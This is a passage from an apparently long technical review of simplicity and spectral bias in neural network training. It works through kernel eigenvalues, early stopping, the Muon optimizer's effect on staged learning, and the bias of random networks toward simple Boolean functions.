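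For example, two neighbouring inputs might have K = 1 with themselves and K = 0.9 with each other. If both errors are +1, the corrections reinforce each other and each error shrinks at a rate of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If the errors are +1 and −1, the corrections nearly cancel and each error shrinks at a rate of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The shared error therefore shrinks 19 times as fast as the opposite errors.

The same happens with many inputs. When the output is missing a slow wave, neighbouring points have similar errors, so correcting one also reduces the others. A missing fast wave produces errors that change sign between neighbours, so the corrections work against each other.

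In general, any set of errors is a sum of patterns (the eigenvectors of K) that each shrink without changing shape. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ that sets its speed. If a pattern's share of the error starts at a(0), then

da/dt = −λa, so a(t) = a(0) · e^(−λt)

A network whose output starts near zero has therefore fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the pattern by time t. This fraction doesn't depend on the pattern's amplitude, which is consistent with the finding that high-frequency waves were still learned after low-frequency ones when their amplitudes were larger.

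The derivation assumes that K stays constant during training. This is accurate for extremely wide networks, whose weights barely need to move, but only approximate for ordinary ones. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) still calls the kernel the dominant theory of spectral bias, but notes that a fixed kernel gives little guidance on redesigning a network of finite width.

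### When to stop training

Suppose the training data contain a slow pattern with amplitude 1 and eigenvalue λ = 1, and a fast pattern with amplitude 0.3 and λ = 0.01. At t = 5 the network has fitted 1 − e^(−5), or about 99%, of the slow pattern, but only 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%, of the fast one.

Whether this is a good time to stop depends on what the fast pattern is. If it is noise, the network has kept nearly all of the signal and has let in an amplitude of only 0.015 of the noise. If it is real, the network is missing an amplitude of 0.285. Here is the squared distance from the truth, adding up both patterns:

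| | Stop at t = 5 | Train to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fast pattern is noise | 0.0003 | 0.09 |
| Fast pattern is real | 0.081 | 0 |

In the noise case, t = 5 is close to the best stopping time. By t = 100, the network has fitted 63% of the noise and the error has risen to 0.036.

The training data and every step of training are identical in the two cases, so nobody can tell from the training loss when to stop. The usual solution is to hold out some data and stop when the error on them begins to rise. This works if the held-out data come from the conditions in which people will use the model, because a real pattern continues into the held-out data and noise does not.

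Early stopping resembles ridge regression, the penalized regression that Parpart and colleagues used to connect heuristics with strong priors. Let c be the amount of a pattern in the fitted function and a its amplitude in the data. A penalty of strength s on squared weights costs more for patterns with small eigenvalues, because producing them takes larger weights. For each pattern, ridge regression minimizes

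(a − c)² + s·c²/λ

Setting the derivative to zero gives c = a · λ/(λ + s). This is how the two methods treat the patterns in the example:

| | Share of slow pattern fitted | Share of fast pattern fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, t = 5 | 99% | 5% |
| Ridge regression, s = 0.2 | 83% | 5% |
| Ridge regression, s = 0.05 | 95% | 17% |

When λt is small, early stopping fits a share of about λt, and ridge regression with s = 1/t fits nearly the same share. On patterns that are easier to learn, early stopping approaches 100% much faster. If the fast pattern is noise, the best ridge setting (s ≈ 0.05) leaves an error of about 0.005, compared with 0.0003 for early stopping and 0.09 for training to the end. Early stopping has such a low error here because the two eigenvalues are far apart. Ridge regression would do better on average if the amplitudes followed the bell-curve prior that its penalty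 corresponds to.

Both methods give some information less weight without discarding any. Every training step uses every example, and the output at t = 5 contains 5% of the fast pattern. If that pattern's amplitude in the data were 6 instead of 0.3, its amplitude in the output would be about 0.29. Take-the-best, by contrast, gives no weight to the cues after the deciding one. So early stopping is a less-is-more effect in computation, but it uses information more like the moderate priors that beat tallying in Parpart and colleagues' tests.

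### Waves on a sphere

Finding which patterns have large eigenvalues requires working out the kernel. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) does this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The patterns are then spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. Their degree k corresponds to frequency. Degree 0 is a constant, degree 1 is a steady slope from one side to the other, and higher degrees oscillate more.

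Cao and colleagues give a lower bound of order d^(−k+1) on the eigenvalue for an even degree k, when the sphere's dimension d is much larger than k. With d = 100, the bound is about 1/100 for degree 2 and one millionth for degree 4. If the true eigenvalues are close to these bounds, degree 4 takes about 10,000 times as many steps to learn as degree 2. Their main theorem covers networks of finite width. With enough units and examples, the error on the patterns with the largest eigenvalues shrinks at least as fast as (1 − λ)^T over T steps, the step-by-step version of e^(−λt), up to a small remainder. Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue in that group.

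Complex patterns also need more data. On a sphere of high dimension d, there are on the order of d^(k−1) independent patterns of degree below k, and n examples can determine at most n of them. A small sample would therefore limit what the network can learn about high-degree patterns, even with unlimited training time.

The eigenvalue is exactly zero for odd degrees from 3 upwards. This idealized network, whose units have no adjustable offsets, therefore discards the information in those patterns. Training never fits them, however strong the evidence for them.

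Cao and colleagues tested the theory on a network with 4,096 hidden units and 1,000 examples, using a target that mixed degrees 1, 2 and 4. They trained it with plain gradient descent, which rules out Adam as the cause of Rahaman's result. The network learned degree 1 first and degree 4 last, even when the higher degrees had larger amplitudes. The order also held for three kinds of unevenly spread inputs, where the spherical harmonics are no longer exactly the kernel's patterns.

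### Frequency depends on the inputs

The result in the two-point example depended only on which inputs are neighbours under K. A pattern can therefore vary quickly in one description of the data and slowly in another.

Rahaman and colleagues showed this by wrapping the line from 0 to 1 into a flower-shaped closed curve in the plane, with a chosen number of petals. The target was again a sum of waves along the curve, now with frequencies from 20 to 200. On a circle with no petals, the network learned the fast waves poorly. With more petals it learned them much more easily, although the target along the curve was the same. When the curve has many petals, a function that changes slowly across the plane can change quickly along the curve.

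*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) finds more generally that, for very deep networks in the fixed-kernel setting, learning favours the principal modes of the dataset, the directions in which the inputs vary most. For many common inputs, those modes are low frequencies. But if the input features are built around another frequency, the network learns waves near that frequency before the slow ones. Engineers already use this by feeding a network sines and cosines of its inputs, known as Fourier features, to concentrate the kernel on a chosen band of frequencies.

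The "low frequencies first" rule therefore depends on both the network and how the data is presented, so whoever prepares the inputs has some control over what counts as simple.

### Measurements on image classifiers

In *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021), Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs adapted the noise test to full-size image classifiers. For each training photograph in CIFAR-10, they moved some of the label's probability from the correct class to the others, by an amount that followed a wave over the space of images. The networks fitted slow waves almost immediately but did not fit the fastest ones within 250 passes through the data.

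Wider networks fitted a given frequency more readily. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) states that widening a network doesn't change how steeply the eigenvalues fall with frequency. These findings can both be true if widening raises all the eigenvalues together, because the network then learns every frequency sooner but still learns the low ones first.

Because the noise test measures what a network can learn, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues devised a second test to measure what it has learned from ordinary labels. They blended one photograph into another in 50 to 100 steps and recorded how abruptly the network's output changed along the way. Among six CIFAR-10 models, the outputs of the more accurate ones changed more smoothly between two photographs of the same class, but more abruptly between photographs of different classes. This difference between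 same-class and different-class blends also grew when they trained a model for longer, gave it more data or used better data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images).

In the ten ImageNet models, trained on 1,000 classes, the gap in smoothness between within-class and between-class paths also widened during training, but outputs within a class became smoother in some models and less smooth in others. One of these models, ResNet50, was less smooth within varied classes than within uniform ones.

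The results count against the idea that a smoother function is always better, although a blend of two photographs is not a natural image, and a link between accuracy and smoothness doesn't prove that one causes the other. An accurate classifier needs to ignore small differences between two pictures of dogs but react sharply to the differences between a dog and a cat. A uniform preference for low frequencies would help with the first task and hinder the second.

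### Activation functions and starting weights

The bias comes partly from the ReLU. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, compared the ReLU with the "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and is zero everywhere else.

For the theory, they fixed everything except the output weights:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(x − i/n), for i = 1, …, n

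With ReLUs, this is a sum of n ramps that start at evenly spaced points. Neighbouring ramps are almost identical, so together they easily produce slow changes, while a fast wiggle requires large weights that nearly cancel. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as n⁴, or roughly 100 million for 100 ramps. Hats of matching width overlap only with their immediate neighbours, and the ratio stays bounded however many hats there are.

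*Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) finds the same fourth power in a similar model. The highest frequency that training can resolve grows with the fourth root of the number of steps, so resolving twice the frequency takes 16 times as many steps. Frequency 50 would take 10,000 times as many as frequency 5.

Hong and colleagues then repeated the ten-wave experiment with deep networks. The ReLU network still had a loss of about 10⁻³ after 80,000 passes, while the Hat networks reached 10⁻²² after 800. The networks also differed in their starting weights and learning rates, so the exact speed-up is hard to interpret, but the Hat networks learned all ten frequencies quickly.

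A training loss of 10⁻²² is an advantage only if everything in the data is worth fitting. When Hong and colleagues added noise to a smooth target, the ReLU network's error on the clean target dipped early in training if the noise was high-frequency, as in Rahaman's experiment. The Hat network's error curves looked much the same for every noise frequency. Early stopping can't separate signal from noise if a network learns both at the same speed.

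*How You Start Matters for Generalization* (Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues, 2022) proves that spectral bias is universal in one sense: for any network trained by gradient descent, the rate at which training changes a frequency component goes to zero as the frequency goes to infinity. This is consistent with the Hat result, because the theorem concerns only the limit and doesn't determine the order in which a network of a given size learns the moderate frequencies it can represent.

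They also show that slow learning of high frequencies isn't enough to produce smooth predictions. They fitted networks to eight points from a sum of two slow waves. ReLU networks drew a smooth curve at every depth. Networks with sinusoidal or Gaussian activation functions gave increasingly erratic curves as they added layers, even though they trained with SGD. The difference came from the random starting weights, which gave the deeper sinusoidal and Gaussian networks a lot of high-frequency content in their output before training. Training that acts slowly on high frequencies is also slow to remove them. The smooth predictions implied by the fraction 1 − e^(−λt) therefore depend partly on its assumption that the output starts near zero.

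### Chaotic systems, where the bias hurts

Scientists who use networks to approximate physical systems often need the high frequencies. In turbulent flow, for example, small eddies carry little energy but affect how the whole flow develops. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) calls spectral bias a form of regularization in some tasks but a hindrance in scientific and engineering tasks.

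A forecasting network typically learns to predict the next moment from the current one, then takes its own prediction as input for the moment after. Small errors in fine detail can grow with every round. Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik (2025), in *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems*, tried to prevent this by adding a term to the loss. The term sorts the prediction's energy into frequency bands and compares each band with the true one:

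(1 − predicted energy / true energy)²

A band with little energy then counts as much as one with a lot.

The first test of the added term used the ten waves, with amplitudes that rose and then fell. After 60,000 steps, a network trained on squared error alone had an error of 0.202, compared with 0.018 with the added term at its best setting. The paper reports an improvement of an order of magnitude at every setting, but its results don't support that. The error was 0.206 with a very small weight on the new term and 0.081 with the largest weight.

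On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case for chaos, one version of the new loss cut the average forecast error over 100 time steps from 0.211 to 0.131, although results varied widely between forecasts. The distribution of energy was still badly wrong. Another version reproduced the energy far better but had a higher forecast error, 0.163, so there was some trade-off between the two goals.

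In two-dimensional turbulence, a convolutional network trained on squared error became unstable in long forecasts. The same network trained with the new loss stayed stable and kept a realistic mix of large and small eddies over 900 steps. But its forecasts were not noticeably closer to the true flow. A long forecast of a chaotic system may only be able to get the statistics right, and those depend on the fine detail that the network trained on squared error lost.

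It is less clear how much of the damage comes from spectral bias. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that networks learn low frequencies first because those dominate the loss, but Rahaman's test, in which amplitude rose with frequency, shows that this can't be the whole explanation. In a turbulent flow, the small eddies are hard for the network to learn, and learning them reduces the squared error only slightly. Changing the loss helps with both problems, so the improvement doesn't show how much each one contributed.

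### Conformal correlators, where it helps

The opposite case also comes from physics. Conformal field theories describe systems that look the same at every magnification, such as a magnet at the exact temperature where it loses its magnetism. Physicists want to know their correlators, functions that give the relation between fluctuations at different points. Along a line, a correlator G has to satisfy a symmetry equation:

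G(z) = (z/(1 − z))^(2Δ) · G(1 − z), for z between 0 and 1

Δ is a known number that depends on the system. The equation has infinitely many solutions, and most of them don't describe any physical system.

Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, trained small networks with two or three hidden layers to satisfy this equation at a few hundred points. They supplied only Δ, the function's behavior near z = 0, and its value at one other point. The networks came within a few percent of the right function across a wide range of theories, including many whose correlators are known exactly. In a harder extension to the complex plane, the largest error in one test was a prediction of 2.110 for an exact value of 2.203.

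Their explanation is that physical correlators are unusually smooth. Under a fixed kernel, gradient descent that starts near zero converges to the solution with the smallest value of Σ cₖ²/λₖ, where cₖ is the amount of pattern k. This is the same ridge penalty as before, and it penalizes high frequencies heavily. Activation functions without kinks give eigenvalues that fall even faster with frequency than the ReLU's, and Ghosh and colleagues got better results with them.

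They also tried a method without a network, fitting polynomials with a penalty that grows with the degree, much like Wilson's. With the right penalty, it matched the known correlators very accurately. But the right penalty varied between correlators, and they couldn't find it without knowing the answer. A fixed penalty worked tolerably for some correlators and poorly for others. The accuracy therefore seems to come from favoring smoothness, and the network's advantage is that its built-in bias toward smooth functions happens to be about right for many correlators at once.

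Simplicity bias helped here because the preference for smooth functions supplied information that the equation lacked. This benefit differs from that of early stopping, since the equation contains no noise and Ghosh and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving. There is also no sign that more information would have made the predictions worse. Nobody has yet proved that physical correlators must be the smoothest solutions. If one were not, the network could satisfy the equation everywhere and still return the wrong function.

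## Learning in stages, and an optimizer that removes the stages

Frequency is hard to measure in real photographs. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) used a cruder measure, comparing networks with a linear classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. The researchers found that early in training, a network correctly classifies mostly the same images as a linear classifier, and that it learns the rest later.

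Comparing accuracies can't show this, because two equally accurate classifiers may be right about different images. Their measure uses mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another. Let Y be the correct label, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's answer:

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

The first term is the information that F gives about the label. The second is the information that F adds about the label once L is known. If the network only copies the linear classifier, the second term is zero and the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance.

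Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks with plain SGD on four binary classification tasks. They computed the explained share, μ / I(F; Y), at the step where the network first matched the linear classifier's performance. Their baseline was a hypothetical classifier with the same accuracy but random errors.

| Task | Best linear accuracy | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by baseline |
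|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Artificial data, straight boundary plus a sine wave | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

(The paper's main text gives the figures 0.80 and 0.31 for the other CIFAR-10 task. Its appendix, followed here, must be right, since a randomly erring classifier with 58% accuracy can explain only about 3% of the performance of another one.)

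The linear classifier explains far more than the baseline. But the abstract's claim that it explains "almost all" of the early improvement is generous, since the classifier leaves a fifth to a quarter of the performance at that step unexplained.

The network kept the linear part as training continued, with μ levelling off near the linear classifier's information about the label and staying there even when the network went on to fit every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues also looked for later stages, using an 18-layer network that reached over 90% accuracy on the "first or last five" task. Small networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers explained 0.68, 0.72 and 0.72 of its performance at the corresponding steps, against baselines of 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40. The stages overlapped more than in the linear case.

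Stopping this network at the linear stage would have left it near 58% accuracy. As with the waves, stopping early helps only if the later stages fit noise.

Even then, fitting the noise may do little harm. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for a linear model in which one feature gives the right label except in a fraction p of cases, and each training example also has its own unique feature. The model can use these unique features to memorize the exceptions. New examples almost never share them, so accuracy on new data still approaches 1 − p. The proof assumes far more features than examples and a reasonable starting point. In a small demonstration, they also started a network from weights fitted partly to random labels. It fit the training data but never improved on new data, so the effects of a starting point, good or bad, can last through training.

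### Why strong components come first

Nakkiran and colleagues left the cause open. The best-understood answer comes from two-layer linear networks, which Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved in 2014.

Take a single input x, two weights u and v, and the prediction u·v·x. If the right answer is s·x, the product a = uv has to grow from near zero to s. With inputs of average squared size 1, the loss is ½(s − uv)², and gradient descent with very small steps gives

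du/dt = v(s − uv) and dv/dt = u(s − uv)

If u and v start out equal, they stay equal, and

da/dt = u · dv/dt + v · du/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

A larger linear network learns a matrix that relates inputs to outputs. This matrix splits into components, each with a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the components, each component follows this equation independently.

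The factor a matters because it makes growth proportional to current size. Each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights, so when both are tiny, neither moves much. Solving the equation from a starting value a₀ gives the time at which a component reaches half its final size:

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

Starting from 0.001, a component of strength 4 reaches half its final size at t ≈ 1.0, and one of strength 1 does so at t ≈ 3.5. The stages are quite distinct. When the strong component is 90% complete, at t ≈ 1.3, the weak one has reached only 1.4% of its final size, and it doesn't pass 10% until t ≈ 2.4. The loss barely changes between those two times.

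Learning in stages requires starting small. With a start of 0.1, the two half-way times are 0.46 and 1.10, so the gap between them is 0.6 instead of 2.4. By contrast, under the fixed kernel that produces the frequency order, the error on every pattern starts shrinking immediately.

### From saddle to saddle

A saddle point is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. One example is the point where all weights are zero. A network that starts near it learns slowly until one component has grown large enough to noticeably reduce the loss, and then improves quickly. Next, it approaches the best solution possible with that one component, which is another saddle, and slows down again. This pattern is called saddle-to-saddle learning, and it makes the loss curve look like a staircase.

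Zhang and colleagues explain why the staircase appears in so many kinds of network. A wider network can reproduce the best solution of a narrower one by copying a unit and splitting its output weight between the copies, and the gradient is zero there too. Units with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the network keeps behaving like a narrower one. Simple solutions are therefore connected by paths along which the network stays simple. Small starting weights can keep training close to those paths, so that in small steps a linear network gains rank, a ReLU network gains kinks and a transformer gains attention heads (the units that combine information from different positions in a sequence).

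The waiting has different causes in different architectures. In linear networks, it comes from the data, as in the example above. In simplified attention, it comes from chance differences between units at the start. Growth there resembles dv/dt = v², which amplifies these differences. If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0005, the second is still at about 0.001 when the first reaches 1.

This leads to two predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding heads to an attention model shortens its plateaus because the largest starting values are then closer together, but adding units to a linear network hardly changes its plateaus. Making all the components equally strong removes the later plateaus in a linear network but not in an attention model.

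The resting points and paths exist in deep networks too, but Zhang and colleagues analyse the course of training only for certain types of two-layer networks, partly with heuristic arguments. Large random starting weights generally remove the stages, and networks with the smooth tanh activation function probably don't have them. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that the best direction out of the first saddle is close to low-rank in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value (the strength of a matrix along one direction) exceeds all others by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4). This is a modest guarantee, since the guaranteed factor reaches 2 only at layer 16.

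Learning simple terms first can also make complex terms learnable. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) measures this with the "leap" of a target function, the largest number of new inputs that the network must combine at once. For inputs of +1 and −1, the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one input to the previous term. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. The paper conjectures that training time grows as a power of the number of inputs, with an exponent that rises with the leap, and proves this for one class of functions.

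Later training does not always make a network more complex in every respect. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) study two-layer networks trained from small starting weights on data that no straight boundary can divide. They prove that the units that matter cluster around a few directions set by the data, however many units the network has. For an XOR pattern, in which opposite corners of a square share a class, the simplicity bias strengthens as the loss approaches zero. The proof assumes that a four-unit network converges as expected, an assumption they checked by experiment.

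Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new conditions, and their image experiments support this. This is compatible with Nakkiran's result, because a network's predictions can become more complex while it relies on fewer distinct features.

### Muon, which equalizes the directions

Plateaus cost training time, and Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, largely avoids them. The gradient for a layer is a matrix G, which splits into directions with different strengths. Gradient descent moves the weights furthest along the strongest directions. Muon gives all of them the same strength:

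G = P S Qᵀ becomes P Qᵀ

Here the columns of P and Q are the directions, and S holds their singular values. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* that Muon trains nearly twice as fast as Adam or SGD. Developers have used Muon for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4.

In the two-weight example, idealized Muon (exact, without momentum and using all the data at every step) moves u and v at a constant speed until the product is right. So

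a(t) = (√a₀ + t)²

and the component is complete at t = √s − √a₀. From 0.001, the component of strength 1 finishes at t ≈ 0.97 and that of strength 4 at t ≈ 1.97. Both grow along the same curve, and the weaker one finishes first because it has less far to go. When it does, the strong component is only a quarter complete.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) present this result for linear networks in *To Use or not to Use Muon* and credit it to *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025). They also prove a similar result for simplified attention, where all heads learn at once.

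The benefit is greatest for very weak components. Under gradient descent, a component of strength 0.1 takes until t ≈ 23 to reach half its size, 22 times as long as the component of strength 4. Under idealized Muon, it finishes first. That should help with rare classes, and Ruan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such updates improved generalization on imbalanced data.

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for drawbacks of this speed in three small experiments. In one, every training image contained a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel whose position also gave the label. An image-recognition network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than one trained with Muon. By the end of training, the SGD network relied more on the digit and the Muon network more on the pixel, although both had seen the same data.

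When the experimenters made the pixel brighter, the ranking reversed and Muon did better on images without the pixel. Simplicity bias therefore protects against a faint shortcut but encourages reliance on a strong one. The comparison also uses each network's peak accuracy on digit-only images, and finding that peak requires test images that lack the shortcut.

The second experiment tested whether a linear network would find structure shared between tasks. The network had seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, seven output channels and a shared middle layer. Each number always had the same correct output, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of source and channel. Networks trained with SGD also produced the right outputs for the other 35 pairs. Networks trained with idealized Muon updates on batches of data fitted the 14 pairs perfectly but did badly on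 the rest. The shared layer had a rank of about 4 after training with SGD, which is all the task requires, and a much higher rank after training with Muon.

For the third, they trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed steps. With a step of 3, for example, a sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5. The training data used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The network trained with SGD handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the familiar step of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly on −2. Presenting the data in a helpful order didn't fix this, but making the network learn its weights in a set order helped.

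In the last two experiments, learning one shared rule instead of a separate rule for each case led to better predictions on new combinations, which is close to a less-is-more effect. But the experimenters designed both tasks to have one shared rule. If the untrained pairs had followed different rules, the SGD network's confident extrapolation would have been wrong. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish what Muon does at larger scale.

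### Results on larger models

Ruan and colleagues tested larger models and viewed Muon more favourably. They trained two image networks, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, on ImageNet, and two language models of 124 and 354 million parameters on web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimizer. Networks trained with Muon had the best average accuracy on images with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortion, although SGD was slightly ahead on blur and digital distortion with the ResNet. Language models trained with Muon also handled typing errors better than those trained with Adam. They left SGD out of the language tests because it doesn't train such models well, so Adam is the more relevant comparison there.

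The features learned with Muon also transferred well. Ruan and colleagues froze the image networks and trained linear classifiers on their features for four new tasks, such as recognizing flowers and cars. Muon matched or beat the other two optimizers in all eight combinations of network and task.

They attribute this to more varied features, measured by effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions a layer's outputs use. In the vision transformer, the average effective rank was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. Dragutinović and colleagues had treated a high effective rank as a sign of memorization. Both interpretations can be right. Four directions were enough for the number task, but a network that must later classify cars and flowers benefits from features its first task hardly needed.

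These tests don't contradict the pixel experiment, because blur and typing errors damage the input without reversing the meaning of a shortcut. Ruan and colleagues also gave every optimizer the same training budget, so part of Muon's advantage may come from training further in the same number of passes. Dragutinović and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-2 models trained with Muon memorized more than those trained with Adam or SGD.

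In an October 2026 reply, *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz question whether Muon removes the stages in practice. They point out that the equal-speed result assumes a gradient computed from all the data. Small batches add noise before Muon equalizes the strengths, which matters because in the simple case equalizing means keeping only the sign. If a true gradient of 4 or 1 comes with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the sign is practically always positive, so both produce the same step. With noise of standard deviation 10, the sign is often wrong, and the average steps are 0.31 and 0.08, which is almost the same 4 to 1 ratio as the true gradients.

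With strong noise, the average growth rate of a component becomes da/dt = √a (s − a), in suitable units of time. The table compares the three cases, all starting from a = 0.001. Each row has its own unit of time, so times can be compared only within a row.

| | Half-way time, s = 4 | Half-way time, s = 1 | Weak component complete when strong one is half-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.04 | 3.45 | 0.8% |
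| Idealized Muon | 1.38 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Muon with strong noise | 0.87 | 1.70 | 19% |

Noise restores the order, but the stages overlap heavily. Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge that their equation does not reproduce the long delays they saw in small-batch simulations, and suggest that their simplified noise model is the reason. More layers make the stages more distinct.

Their clearest evidence of a benefit comes from a 20-layer model in which each weight acts on one input and only a few inputs matter. Sign-based updates fitted the training set using many irrelevant inputs when each step used all the data, but they found the few relevant inputs when the steps used small batches or artificial noise.

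When a vision transformer was trained on ImageNet with Muon, smaller batches gave a lower effective rank, and larger batches tended to reduce accuracy. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. Noise from batching also can't be a complete remedy, since the Muon networks in the pixel and number experiments were trained on batches and still failed.

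The theory also assumes that Muon equalizes the strengths exactly. In practice, Muon only approximates this, using a fixed number of steps. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) examines how the number of steps and other numerical settings can change which solution the optimizer tends to reach.

The tuning of SGD can matter as much as the choice of optimizer. In Das and colleagues' experiment on the size of the starting weights, switching from SGD to Adam or Muon at the same low learning rate cut the spread in accuracy to about 4 percentage points, while training with SGD for 5,000 passes barely narrowed it. But a well-tuned SGD recipe removed the spread and reached 94.2% accuracy. Comparing Adam and Muon with badly tuned SGD can therefore make them look better than they are.

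### People and networks on the same task

People can also learn in stages. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 87 people learn to sort drawings of bees into good and bad. The eight possible bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, with two options for each. A rule based on one feature did better than guessing but sorted some bees wrongly. Participants saw all eight bees in each of 48 rounds and received feedback after every choice. The researchers also trained a network with 20 hidden units on the same task, using Adam and small starting weights, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

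People and networks both learned the bees that fit the simple rules before the exceptions. The sensitivity of their answers, meaning the number of single-feature changes that would flip an answer, also rose during learning. For example, if a bee is good when at least two of its three features are of the good kind, a one-feature rule has a sensitivity of 1 for every bee, while the correct rule has an average sensitivity of 1.5. The researchers had to infer the human participants' rules from their choices, using a statistical model that distinguishes a complicated rule from guessing.

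One-feature rules resemble take-the-best, but they don't produce a less-is-more effect during this training. The labels contain no noise and every bee appears in every round, so in the two-out-of-three example, relying on one feature limits accuracy to 75%.

In the test that followed, each bee had one feature hidden, and participants got no feedback. The analysis covered 20 people who had mastered a problem in which any of the three features could serve as the simple rule. The more their choices had followed a feature during learning, the more they followed it in the test.

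If half the bees were good, that problem must have been a two-out-of-three rule (up to which value of each feature counts as good), and the habit wouldn't reduce accuracy. Either visible feature gives the right answer when the two agree, and no strategy can beat chance when they disagree, because the answer then depends on the hidden feature. So the result shows that people kept using what they had learned first, but the test couldn't show whether doing so helped or hurt them. Rubruck and colleagues report the hidden-feature test only for people, so the parallel with networks covers the order of learning but not the generalization that followed.

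## Boolean functions: how much of the bias lies in the network itself

The frequency order and the stages of learning both come from the way gradient descent changes the weights. But a network could also favour simple functions for a reason unrelated to training. If most settings of the weights produce a simple function, almost any method of finding weights that fit the data will tend to find one. Researchers have tested this with experiments that don't use gradient descent.

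### Networks with random weights

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations. A Boolean function gives a yes-or-no answer for each combination, so it can be written as a list of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. The network can produce almost all of them. The researchers drew its weights at random, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this up to 10¹⁰ times without any training.

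If all functions were equally likely, 10¹⁰ draws would practically never give the same one twice. In fact, some functions came up again and again. Their probabilities closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r)

where r is the function's rank, from most to least common. The most common function therefore has a probability of about 1%, whereas an even split would give it 3 × 10⁻³⁹. All the common functions were simple in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of answers a great deal. Probability also correlated with other measures of simplicity, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function.

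If the formula holds for even the rarest functions, probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because 10¹⁰ draws can only measure probabilities down to about 10⁻¹⁰.

A single unit shows how random weights can make some functions more likely than others. Suppose it outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise, where the inputs are +1 or −1 and w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. There are 16 Boolean functions of two inputs. Half of the time, one of the three random numbers is larger in absolute value than the other two combined, and the output is then constant or depends on only one input. This produces six functions, each with probability 1/12. The other half of the time, the unit computes one of eight "and" and "or" functions, each with probability 1/16. The last two functions, "the inputs are equal"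 and "the inputs differ", never occur because a single unit cannot compute them. The bias among the functions it can compute is slight, whereas the larger network has a very strong bias even though it can compute nearly every function.

### Equal weight for every level of complexity

Random networks tend to compute simple functions, but this doesn't prove that trained networks predict well because of that bias. Testing this requires changing the bias and seeing whether predictions get worse, and with ReLUs the bias barely changes however one draws the weights. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues therefore used tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, and drew the weights of a ten-layer network from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Raising σ moves the network from an ordered regime into a chaotic one, where small differences between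 inputs grow from layer to layer and random networks compute more complex functions.

The probabilities of the functions before training form a prior. How strong must its preference for simplicity be? A single simple function can be far more likely than any single complex one, and the network can still be likely to compute something complex, because complex functions are so much more numerous. About 2^K functions have complexity K, measured as the length in bits of their shortest description. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the total for that level is

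2^K × 2^(−K) = 1

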